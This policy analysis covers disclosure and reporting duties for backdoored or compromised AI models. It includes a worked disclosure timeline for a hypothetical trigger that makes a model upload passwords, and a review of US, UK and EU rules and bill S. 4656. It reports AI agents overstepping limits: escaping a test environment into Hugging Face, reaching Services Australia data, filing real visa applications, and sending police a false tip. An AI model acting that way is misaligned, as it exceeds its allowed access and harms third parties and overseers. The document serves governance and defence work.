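Companies without a disclosure programme can follow *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide that CISA and four partner agencies published in July 2026. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guide is for software makers and online services, and covers the scope of testing, the handling of reports and the assignment of CVE numbers.

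### AI is shortening embargoes

Embargoes are getting shorter because people with AI tools often find the same flaw independently. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that 11 people found one flaw within six weeks, and that a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw collapsed within hours. Linux developers now tell anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among software maintainers, Lang (2026) reported duplicate findings at Red Hat, and Coopersmith (2026) quoted another maintainer who was "sorely tempted" to give up embargoes for such flaws.

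From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will have shorter disclosure deadlines than Project Zero. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the time makers have from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the company normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended.

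Maintainers may not be able to keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

The argument about duplicate discoveries applies strongly to open-weight models, because anyone can run the same public scanner on the same public file. But retraining a model may take months, far longer than correcting a few lines of code. Under a 30-day deadline, finders would often publish a backdoor before a clean replacement exists. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines for findings that are exceptionally complex to fix, and a backdoored model would probably qualify.

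### A worked disclosure

Suppose a researcher scans a popular open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and 2,000 public derivatives. The scanner recovers a phrase that makes the model upload the user's passwords to an outside server when running as an agent. There is no sign of who planted the backdoor.

The researcher tests the phrase on an isolated machine with fake passwords. The model attempts the upload on 184 of 200 prompts with the phrase and on none of the 200 without it. A clean model never attempts it, with or without the phrase. The researcher saves the file, records its hash and starts the disclosure period by contacting CERT/CC. The table shows one reasonable timeline under a 90-day deadline.

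| Day | Recipients | What they receive | What the researcher withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CERT/CC | The file, its hash, the trigger, the test results and the method of discovery | Nothing |
| 3 | Developer's security team | The hash, the trigger and the test results, with a request to preserve logs, data and checkpoints | The method of discovery |
| 3 | Model library and the largest known operators | The same evidence, for blocking the trigger and testing derivatives | The method of discovery |
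| 7 | Public | The model's name, affected hashes, the publication date, and advice to cut the model's access to passwords and the network | The trigger, the upload command and the method |
| 7–30 | Owners of derived models | The library's test result for each public model, and an offer to test private ones | The trigger, unless an owner needs it and agrees to the embargo |
| 30 | Public | An advisory and CVE number, if one is available, with any replacement model and its test results | The trigger and the method |
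| 90 | Public | The trigger, the test code, the method and any findings about who planted the backdoor | Nothing |

The three-day delay gives CERT/CC time to reproduce the result and download its own copy of the model. An innocent developer loses very little time. The library then has to run 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it on each of the 2,000 derivatives, which means generating 800,000 answers, though they can be short.

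The warning on day 7 is the most debatable step. It gives other people a reason to scan the model, and some of them may find the trigger before most owners have acted. Waiting would protect users from those people but not from whoever planted the backdoor, and owners can follow the advice to cut off passwords and network access without a fix. If the backdoor only made a chatbot rude, the researcher could reasonably wait until day 30.

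Publishing the trigger on day 90 will put some people at risk, because they will still be running the old model. But owners of private copies need the trigger to test them, and many will never have contacted the library. If somebody finds the trigger in an operator's logs before day 90, attackers are already using the backdoor, and the researcher should publish within about a week.

This procedure is voluntary and reaches only the people somebody can identify. A defence ministry that runs a derivative of the model on a closed network won't appear in the library's records. Unless a law or contract requires the developer to tell the ministry sooner, it may learn of the backdoor only from the public warning on day 7.

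## Reporting duties already in force

A US defence contract can require a supplier to tell the Department of Defense about a security failure within three days. The duty comes from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules. The clause's current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects sensitive information on contractors' computers. It doesn't mention AI models, so whether a developer has to report an attack on a model depends largely on what else is on the computer that holds it.

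### The 72-hour rule in defence contracts

A contractor must report an event that meets both of these conditions:

- It is a cyber incident, meaning "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise a computer system or the information on it, or have an actual or potential adverse effect on either.
- It affects an unclassified contractor system that handles covered defence information, the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical, such as military transport.

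Covered defence information is unclassified information that law or government policy requires its holders to protect, such as technical data with a military use. The department may have marked it and given it to the contractor, or the contractor may have produced it for the contract.

The contractor has 72 hours from discovering the incident to report it through a Defense Department website. A contractor that doesn't notice an intrusion for six months therefore hasn't missed the deadline. Filing the report requires a digital certificate approved by the department, so a contractor without one has to obtain it first.

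The contractor must also find out which computers, accounts and data the attacker reached. It must keep copies of the affected systems and the relevant network records for at least 90 days after the report, in case the department requests them. If it isolates malicious software, it must send a sample to the department's Cyber Crime Center. The department can demand further information or equipment for a forensic investigation, and it can share what it learns with organisations whose work the incident may affect. Subcontractors that handle covered information have the same duties and must give the main contractor their report number.

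The US Department of Defense expects 1,971 companies and other organisations to make about 16,200 submissions a year under its cyber and cloud rules, each taking about 25 minutes, according to the Federal Register's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing*. Filling in the form is a small burden, but investigating a suspected backdoor takes far longer.

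### Applying the clause to a model

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chat model on one group of servers. It then fine-tunes a copy for the department on a separate system, using restricted aircraft repair manuals. Only the second system handles covered defence information.

If an outsider breaks into the second system and copies the fine-tuned weights, the company has to report it within 72 hours, because unauthorised copying is a compromise and the intruder has reached a protected system. The weights may themselves be covered defence information, since the company produced them for the contract and the model may be able to repeat parts of the manuals.

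If the outsider steals the general model's weights from the first group of servers, the clause probably doesn't require a report. But the outsider can then study that model, which is closely related to the department's, for as long as they like, looking for weaknesses in both.

The clause's definition of "compromise" includes copying information to unauthorised media, but its definition of "cyber incident" also requires the use of a computer network. A strict reader could therefore conclude that an employee who steals the fine-tuned weights by carrying them out of the building on a portable drive hasn't caused a cyber incident.

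If an intruder overwrites a checkpoint on the second system, the company clearly must report it. An unauthorised change counts as a compromise, and a potential adverse effect is enough. The company therefore doesn't have to prove that the new weights contain a backdoor, which scans may never confirm.

The intrusion into the first group of servers doesn't trigger the clause by itself. It is less clear whether the clause applies once the company copies the altered weights to the second system for fine-tuning. The intruder's action may then have an adverse effect on a protected system, although the intruder never entered it. A cautious company would report this, but another could argue that the incident happened elsewhere.

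It is also unclear whether the company would have to send the altered checkpoint to the Cyber Crime Center. The clause defines malicious software as software or firmware meant to perform an unauthorised process that does harm, and gives viruses and other "code-based" threats as examples. A backdoored model performs an unauthorised process, but its weights are numbers and don't infect the computer that runs them. The department could still ask for the checkpoint for its forensic investigation.

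The 90-day period is short for this kind of investigation. If the company reports the overwritten checkpoint on 10 February, it may delete its copies of the affected systems after 11 May. Someone who discovers the trigger in July may then have nothing to compare it with. The clause also doesn't specifically require the company to keep the training data, earlier checkpoints or random seeds, unless they are on an affected system.

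A backdoor learned from poisoned public web pages is the hardest case. Posting a poisoned page is an action on a computer network, and a backdoor is an adverse effect on the model. Read broadly, the clause requires the contractor to report the backdoor if the model is on a protected system. But nobody broke into that system, and the contractor collected the text itself. The clause also requires the contractor to identify compromised computers, servers and user accounts, and here there are none. This suggests that its drafters had intrusions in mind, which gives the contractor a reasonable argument for not reporting.

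The clause also doesn't say when a company has "discovered" a backdoor. A scanner's flag may be a false alarm, so a company could argue that the 72 hours start only when somebody has confirmed the trigger, and then delay its report by investigating slowly.

Even this limited duty applies only if the clause is in the contract. The department leaves it out when buying only commercially available off-the-shelf items, according to *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, an analysis by the US law firm Miles & Stockbridge. That exception could cover a model that the department buys in the same form as every other customer. It is less likely to cover one that the developer runs on its own servers, because federal purchasing rules define off-the-shelf items as supplies, not services.

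### Cleared contractors and cloud suppliers

Companies with permission to handle classified information have further duties under the National Industrial Security Program (32 CFR part 117). A cleared defence contractor must immediately tell the Department of Defense about a cyber incident on a system approved for its classified work. The report must describe the attacker's technique, include a sample of any malicious software the contractor has isolated, and summarise the defence information at risk.

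The same rules require cleared companies to promptly report to the FBI any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of their locations. This duty applies regardless of which server the attacker reached or whether he used a network, so it could cover the employee with the portable drive or an intruder who altered the general model. It probably wouldn't cover poisoned web pages, because the attacker did nothing at the company's locations.

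A separate clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, requires companies that supply cloud computing to the department to report every cyber incident related to the service they provide under the contract, whether or not covered defence information is involved. This is probably the most useful rule now in force for a model that the department reaches through a supplier's servers, because an intruder who replaced the model's weights would have interfered with the service. The clause doesn't set a 72-hour limit, although the department's technical requirements for cloud services can set reporting times.

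If a contractor rents cloud storage for covered defence information, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* makes the contractor responsible for the cloud company's compliance. The cloud company must meet a security standard equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a baseline for US government cloud services, and follow the same rules as the contractor on reporting, malware and preserving evidence.

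### What changed for defence contractors in 2026

In February the department moved its instructions on using clause 7012 to a different part of DFARS as part of a wider rewrite of federal purchasing rules. Miles & Stockbridge found that the clause kept its number and its duties. The department made the change through temporary exceptions, called class deviations, and making it permanent will require a formal process that will probably take several years. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* has already replaced the original version of the deviation. Contractors may see old and new wording in different contracts for some time.

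The department has also suspended the second phase of its scheme for certifying contractors' security, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). That phase was due to start in November and would have made much wider use of outside assessors. Under the memo of 13 July that suspended it, officials may still require contractors to assess themselves, and the security requirements in clause 7012 still apply, as a later notice from the Department of War (2026) confirms. Contractors must therefore still report incidents, but fewer outsiders will check whether their access controls and logs are good enough to detect one.

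### Section 1513: a rule for the model itself

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework would cover many of these gaps. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

The section differs from clause 7012 mainly in what it protects. It defines covered technology to include the model's weights, source code, training data and methods, and the software used to evaluate it. The framework must deal with data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats and "incident reporting procedures". Stolen weights and an altered checkpoint would both be within its scope, whether or not the same server also held aircraft manuals. Poisoned web data would be too, if it affected a model the department had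 acquired.

The department must then amend DFARS, or take similar action, to require its contractors to follow the framework if they are hired to develop, deploy, store or host a covered model. The strictest requirements must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the risk of slowing AI development, and tailor the rules narrowly to each contractor's role.

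Section 1513 doesn't itself require companies to report incidents. It doesn't define an incident, set a reporting deadline or specify who should receive reports. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that it also sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The department only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a finished framework or of a contract clause based on it.

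Section 1513 requires the department to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, which isn't an encouraging precedent. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and didn't take effect until late 2025, and the department has since suspended its next phase.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to set a department-wide policy on AI security and to report to Congress by 31 August 2026. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the report must identify gaps in current practice and recommend any new powers the department needs. The report could recommend a reporting duty for model developers, but wouldn't create one.

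### The British rule, and Australia's review

The UK Ministry of Defence also relies on contracts. Its standard cyber security condition, DEFCON 658, applies to contracts that involve the ministry's information and carry a cyber risk. Under the 2022 edition, suppliers must notify the ministry in writing as soon as they know or believe that an incident has or may have happened. They can send initial details and add the rest later.

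The British condition is stricter than the American clause in two ways. The supplier can't wait 72 hours to report, and it must report even if it only believes that an incident may have happened. The definition of an incident also includes unauthorised access to a computer system and misuse of the ministry's information, whether or not the attacker acts through a network. This more easily covers an employee who leaves with the weights on a drive. But the condition is still tied to the ministry's contracts and information, so a developer with no such contract has no duty under it, even if a British defence supplier has built a product on its open-weight model.

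Australia is considering a broader duty on AI companies after an OpenAI agent gained access to data at Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government in mid-September. The government then accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, which include considering mandatory reports of AI security incidents within fixed periods, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. This would be a civilian rule and is not yet in force.

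### Civilian duties that may cover the same event

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dormant backdoor does not count as one.

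The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories should send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code lists theft of weights as an example of such a breach. An intruder's change to a checkpoint would probably qualify too, but a backdoor the model learned from public web pages probably wouldn't unless it caused harm.

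The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied exclusively for military or defence purposes. Having an army among its customers doesn't by itself exempt a general-purpose model. But the report goes to the AI Office, which has no general duty to pass it to a defence ministry.

Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

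This is the only rule described here that directly requires reports of vulnerabilities as well as incidents, but a manufacturer that finds a backdoor in its product has to report it only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. The law defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of weights on its own counts as a product. A coding assistant sold with a backdoored model inside it much more clearly counts. Products made exclusively for defence are exempt.

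California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. The definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, their modification and their theft, but only if these lead to death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore discover that an intruder had stolen its weights and planted a backdoor, and owe the state no report because nobody had been hurt. Other parts of the definition cover catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

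In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. But Californian officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that in November a panel of experts convened by California's governor proposed cutting the 15 days to 48 hours and expanding incident reporting. A shorter deadline alone would not require developers to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

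New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but the act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | A cyber incident affecting covered defence information, a system that handles it, or operationally critical support | 72 hours after discovery | US Department of Defense |
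| DFARS 252.239-7010 | A cyber incident related to a cloud service under a defence contract | None in the clause | US Department of Defense |
| US rules for cleared contractors | A cyber incident on a classified system | Immediately | US Department of Defense |
| US rules for cleared contractors | Possible espionage or sabotage at a company location | Promptly | FBI |
| UK DEFCON 658 | A known or suspected cyber incident under a contract with this condition | Immediately | UK Ministry of Defence |
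| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | National response team and ENISA |
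| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident; weight theft or tampering counts only if it causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

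Under these rules, a developer can be required to report an attack to a civilian regulator but not to the armed forces. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 7 December 2026 that an intruder has overwritten a checkpoint of its general-purpose model. Nobody has been hurt, and the servers held no defence information. If the developer has signed the EU code, it should probably report to the AI Office by Saturday. It does not have to report to California. It has to tell the US Department of Defense only if they have another link, such as a cloud contract for the affected model. Without such a link, a department that uses a model built on that checkpoint may never learn of the attack.

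### The White House statement

On 9 October 2026 the White House appeared to announce a much broader duty. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump created to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force's leaders said, calling it a "critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), on the news site Axios, includes the full text of the statement.

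The statement followed a report from Anthropic about its own models. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Neither case involved a backdoor, but the task force's demand covers incidents of every kind.

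On its own, the statement probably creates no legal duty. Officials can force a private company to report only if a statute, regulation or contract gives them that power, and the statement doesn't cite a law that does. It also doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name an office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues noted that it left penalties and enforcement unclear.

The statement refers to a one-page memorandum of understanding between Trump and the leading AI companies, in which the companies promised controls and audits of their models and regular meetings on safety standards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the standards as voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding". A company that broke such a promise would embarrass itself, but it is hard to see how the government could sue to enforce it.

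The task force did not quickly turn its demand into a rule. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It assigned Emil Michael, the defence under-secretary for research and engineering, to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. On 12 November he was still reporting progress on national standards for these reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

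The government can still put pressure on companies that ignore the task force. Michael has said he would use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The department could also add a reporting clause to its next contract with a developer, which would give that developer an enforceable duty to report. For now, companies that sell to the government have good commercial reasons to report, but anonymous publishers of open-weight models have almost none.

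The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It lists ten voluntary practices, including "Notify Government". Its main new term is "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator.

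Backdoors fit this definition badly. The guidance treats the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, because an attacker directed them, so they aren't the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its instructions. If a trigger causes an agent to upload passwords, its operator should treat this as a conventional cybersecurity incident. But the operator may not know about the trigger at first and would see only an agent doing something nobody had asked for. A reporting system that sorts incidents by cause therefore needs to accept reports of incidents whose cause is still unknown.

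By November the task force had moved towards encouraging companies to report. Its officials urged government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian outlet relaying a Bloomberg report. They thought the agencies' existing standards for taking action might deter companies from sharing important information. This was a recommendation, so a developer that reported a backdoor couldn't yet rely on it for protection.

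## US bills that name backdoors and access-control failures

No rule now in force clearly requires a developer to tell the US Department of Defense that it has found a dormant backdoor in a general-purpose model. S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require this of some suppliers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill on 2 June 2026. Section 2(5) lists the events that a company would have to report, including the discovery of a backdoor or a failure of access controls. Section 5 covers the reports' deadlines, contents and recipients. Most of the rest of the bill limits how the department may use AI, for example by banning its use to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

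### Who would have to report

The duty applies to a "covered contractor", meaning a company that develops or provides a frontier AI model to the department under a contract. A model counts as "frontier" here only if the Secretary of Defense designates it, although the term usually refers to the most capable models. The Secretary can designate a large or general-purpose model that matters to national security because of its scale, abilities, potential for misuse or the way the department uses it.

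The bill sets no deadline for these designations and doesn't name any model that the Secretary must include. If the Secretary designated none, no company would have to report anything. A list of only the largest commercial models would omit a small open-weight model inside a logistics tool, where a backdoor could do just as much damage.

The duty would apply to companies through their contracts, as the existing 72-hour rule does. The department would have to put a reporting clause in new contracts from 30 days after the bill became law, and add one to existing contracts within 90 days. Section 5 doesn't require contractors to pass the duty on to subcontractors. If a developer licensed its model to a defence contractor, the contractor would have to report, but it might know only what the developer chose to tell it. Someone who published an open-weight model that a contractor later downloaded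 would have no duty to report.

A covered company's duty to report extends to any model it has developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted or provided, whether or not the department uses that model. If an intruder overwrote a checkpoint of a supplier's general-purpose model, S. 4656 would require the supplier to report it within 72 hours, even if the servers held no defence information.

The word "hosted" extends the duty further. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Google and five other companies agreed in May to put advanced AI on the department's classified networks. Cloud companies also run models for thousands of customers with no connection to the armed forces. If one of these companies became a covered contractor, the bill's literal wording would require it to tell the department about the theft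 of any such customer's model. Gillibrand probably didn't intend this, and the department could address it in the guidance the bill requires.

### The seven kinds of covered incident

| Item in section 2(5) | What it covers | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including by the model itself, and credible evidence of attempts or of material vulnerabilities related to theft | 72 hours |
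| B | Attempts by a foreign adversary to reach or influence sensitive AI information or systems, including through insiders | 72 hours |
| C | A compromised supply chain that could reasonably affect a model provided to the department | 72 hours |
| D | Poisoning or tampering that affects training data, checkpoints, system prompts, safety filters, monitoring, testing or updates | 72 hours |
| E | Discovery of a material vulnerability, exploit, backdoor or access-control failure that could let someone alter, extract, degrade or misuse a model | 7 days |
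| F | Materially concerning model behaviour that the department didn't already know about, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action | 7 days |
| G | Any other incident for which the Secretary decides that the department needs timely notice | None |

Only item E names backdoors. It applies if the flaw could let somebody misuse the model, so a contractor would have to report a dormant backdoor. Unlike the EU and Californian rules, it doesn't require an attack or an injury. Item E would also cover a former employee's account that can still overwrite checkpoints, even if nobody has used it since the employee left.

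The bill doesn't define "backdoor", but this matters less because item E also covers vulnerabilities in general. A contractor that finds a phrase that makes its model misbehave doesn't have to establish whether somebody planted the response or the model learned it by accident.

The word "material" is harder to interpret because the grammar leaves it unclear whether it describes only the vulnerability or also the exploit, the backdoor and the access-control failure. On the narrower reading, a wrong file permission that lasted an hour would be a covered incident. A jailbreak is an exploit that permits misuse, and users find new ones constantly, so without a materiality test the department would receive an enormous number of reports.

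Item D usefully covers poisoning that doesn't involve a break-in, such as poisoned public web pages, which fit the existing 72-hour rule badly. But it has no materiality test, and any large collection of web text contains some pages that people wrote to manipulate search engines or AI models. Read literally, item D would require a developer to report a single poisoned page in its training data, even if the model had learned nothing from it.

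If a contractor builds on another developer's model and learns that the original had a backdoor, its supply chain has arguably been compromised under item C, and it has 72 hours to report. It must report if there is a reasonable possibility that the model it supplied is affected, even if it hasn't shown that the backdoor survived its own fine-tuning.

Item B depends on who the attacker is, which investigators often don't know in the first three days. This makes little difference for tampering, because item D applies to any attacker. Item B mainly adds coverage of failed attempts, such as a foreign agent who hides his affiliations when applying for a job with access to training data.

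Item F would help when a contractor sees a backdoor's effects before it knows about the trigger. If an agent uploads a file nobody asked it to upload, it has taken an unauthorised autonomous action, which the contractor can report without knowing the cause.

### Problems in the drafting

A backdoor planted through poisoned data falls under both item D and item E, which have different deadlines. The bill has no rule for such cases. The contractor apparently has to meet both deadlines, so the shorter one should apply.

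The seven-day deadline would seldom be the only one that applies to a confirmed backdoor. A contractor could argue that the 72 hours run from the discovery of poisoning, and that it has so far discovered only a backdoor. This argument is fair while the strange response might still be an accidental shortcut, but much weaker once tests show that the model responds to an odd phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which it is very unlikely to have learned by accident. If somebody planted the backdoor, they must have tampered with the data, the code or the weights. Item D lists data and checkpoints but not training code, although item C may cover that.

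Items A and E overlap in a similar way. Item A includes material vulnerabilities related to the theft of weights, which have a 72-hour deadline. The contractor therefore has 72 hours to report the former employee's account if it can read the weights, but seven days if it can overwrite them without being able to read them. The longer deadline has no obvious security reason, since somebody who can overwrite the weights can plant a backdoor.

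The seven-day period begins when the contractor "discovers a behavior" that the department's guidance specifies, or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. This wording suits item F, but an account with too many permissions isn't a behaviour, so on a literal reading the period never starts for an access-control failure. The contract would still require a report at some point. For a backdoor, the period might start only when somebody has activated the trigger and seen what the model does.

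A court would probably read "behavior" loosely, because otherwise the deadline would have almost no effect on item E. But the contractor must decide within days, and a lawyer who wants to delay has a reasonable argument for doing so. Replacing "behavior" with "covered incident" would remove the problem.

The reasonable-person test is useful because a company can't avoid it by claiming that its managers thought the flaw trivial. But the test applies only to what the company has discovered, and section 5 doesn't require a contractor to scan its models or check its access logs.

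Item G has no deadline because section 5 sets deadlines only for items A to F. The Secretary could set one in the guidance, which must cover reporting procedures and timelines. Item G is also of limited use for a hidden incident, because the Secretary can't decide that notice of a particular incident is necessary without already knowing something about it. It would work better for types of incident that the Secretary announces in advance.

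The rule on notifying Congress cites the wrong subsection. The Secretary must notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers within seven days of receiving an initial report "under subsection (b)", but that subsection covers guidance. The reference should be to subsection (c), under which contractors file their reports. The error may not matter much in practice, because the seven days also run from the department's own discovery of an incident, and a department that has read a report about an incident has arguably discovered it.

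The bill would require new contracts to contain the reporting clause from day 30 after enactment, but the guidance isn't due until day 90, and the department has until day 180 to revise its purchasing rules. A company that signed a contract on day 30 could therefore spend two months under a reporting duty without the official examples meant to explain it.

### What the department and Congress would receive

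An initial report would have to cover the following, as far as the contractor knows it at the time:

- what happened, when it happened and when the contractor discovered it
- the affected model, system or training environment
- the known or suspected method of attack
- whether anyone reached or altered the weights, training data, system prompts, source code, test data, safety systems or software dependencies
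- the actual or possible effect on the department's missions, users and decisions
- what the contractor has done to contain, repair or investigate the problem
- whether it has told any other federal agency

The Secretary could add to this list and has good reason to do so for backdoors, because the bill doesn't specifically require the details the department would need to reproduce the result, such as the trigger, the file's hash and the rate of the target behaviour with and without the trigger. Section 5 also doesn't require the contractor to preserve logs, training data or old checkpoints.

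The contractor may have difficulty assessing the effect on missions because it often won't know what the department uses its model for. The department has to make that assessment itself, so the report must reach the right people. Contractors would send initial reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, whose office is already building a warning system for the White House's task force.

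The bill then requires the Secretary to pass on reports "submitted to the Secretary". Recipients include the contracting officer, the department's AI and information chiefs, its head of purchasing, the NSA's AI security centre and the commander of US Cyber Command. The quoted wording probably covers initial reports, which go to the Under Secretary, because the Under Secretary works for the Secretary. The lack of a deadline for passing reports on is a more serious problem. Congress must receive notice within seven days, but the people who could block a trigger or withdraw the model have no such guarantee. The list also omits the units that use the model, though the Secretary may add them.

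Cyber Command also attacks foreign networks, so it could have a reason to keep a reported vulnerability secret and use it. Section 5 requires procedures to protect proprietary and security-sensitive information, but it doesn't limit how the department may use a reported vulnerability or require anyone to warn the model's other users.

The notice to Congress is a shorter version of the contractor's report. It covers the incident, the dates, the affected model, the suspected method, the possible effect on the department, and the response. The Secretary must also update the committees as material information becomes available.

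Section 5 sets no specific penalty for a contractor that fails to report. Because the duty would be part of the contract, the department could treat a failure to report as a breach and use its ordinary remedies, up to ending the contract. It might hesitate to do this to a supplier it depends on. The bill also doesn't protect contractors that report, so a company that reports an access-control failure would give the department evidence that it may have broken other terms of the contract.

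The bill also leaves other reporting duties in place. If an intruder altered a checkpoint on a system that held covered defence information, the contractor would also have to report the incident under the existing 72-hour rule. The same department would then receive two reports on the same event through different channels.

### From a suspicious scan to Congress

Suppose S. 4656 is law, the guidance is in force, and the Secretary has designated a model that a contractor fine-tuned for the department. When the contractor scans the model, the scanner flags it and returns an unusual phrase.

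| Day | What the contractor learns or does | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scanner flags the model. | Probably none, because the flag may well be a false alarm |
| 2 | Testers find that the phrase makes the model upload fake passwords on 90 of 100 prompts. A clean model never does this. | A backdoor under item E, so a report is due by day 9 |
| 5 | Engineers find the phrase in 400 fine-tuning examples, all from one outside supplier's account. | Poisoning under item D, so a report is due by day 8 |
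| 8 | The contractor sends its initial report. | The Secretary must notify the committees by day 15 |
| 12 | Logs show that somebody had stolen the supplier's password. | The contractor must send an update, for which the bill sets no deadline |
| 15 | The Secretary notifies the Armed Services Committees. | Further updates as material information becomes available |

The discovery on day 5 brings the deadline forward by a day. If the engineers had never found the poisoned examples, the contractor could have waited until day 9, and Congress might not have heard until day 16. A cautious contractor would treat the result on day 2 as evidence of tampering and report by day 5, and the committees would hear by day 12. It could also report on day 2 and send the rest later.

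This schedule is weakest between the flag and the test. Item A covers "credible evidence" of attempts to steal weights, but items D and E have no equivalent for a suspected backdoor. The bill sets no time limit for investigating a flag, so if the contractor waited a month, every later date would be delayed by a month. The bill also doesn't specify whether a contractor that chose not to test the phrase would count as having discovered anything.

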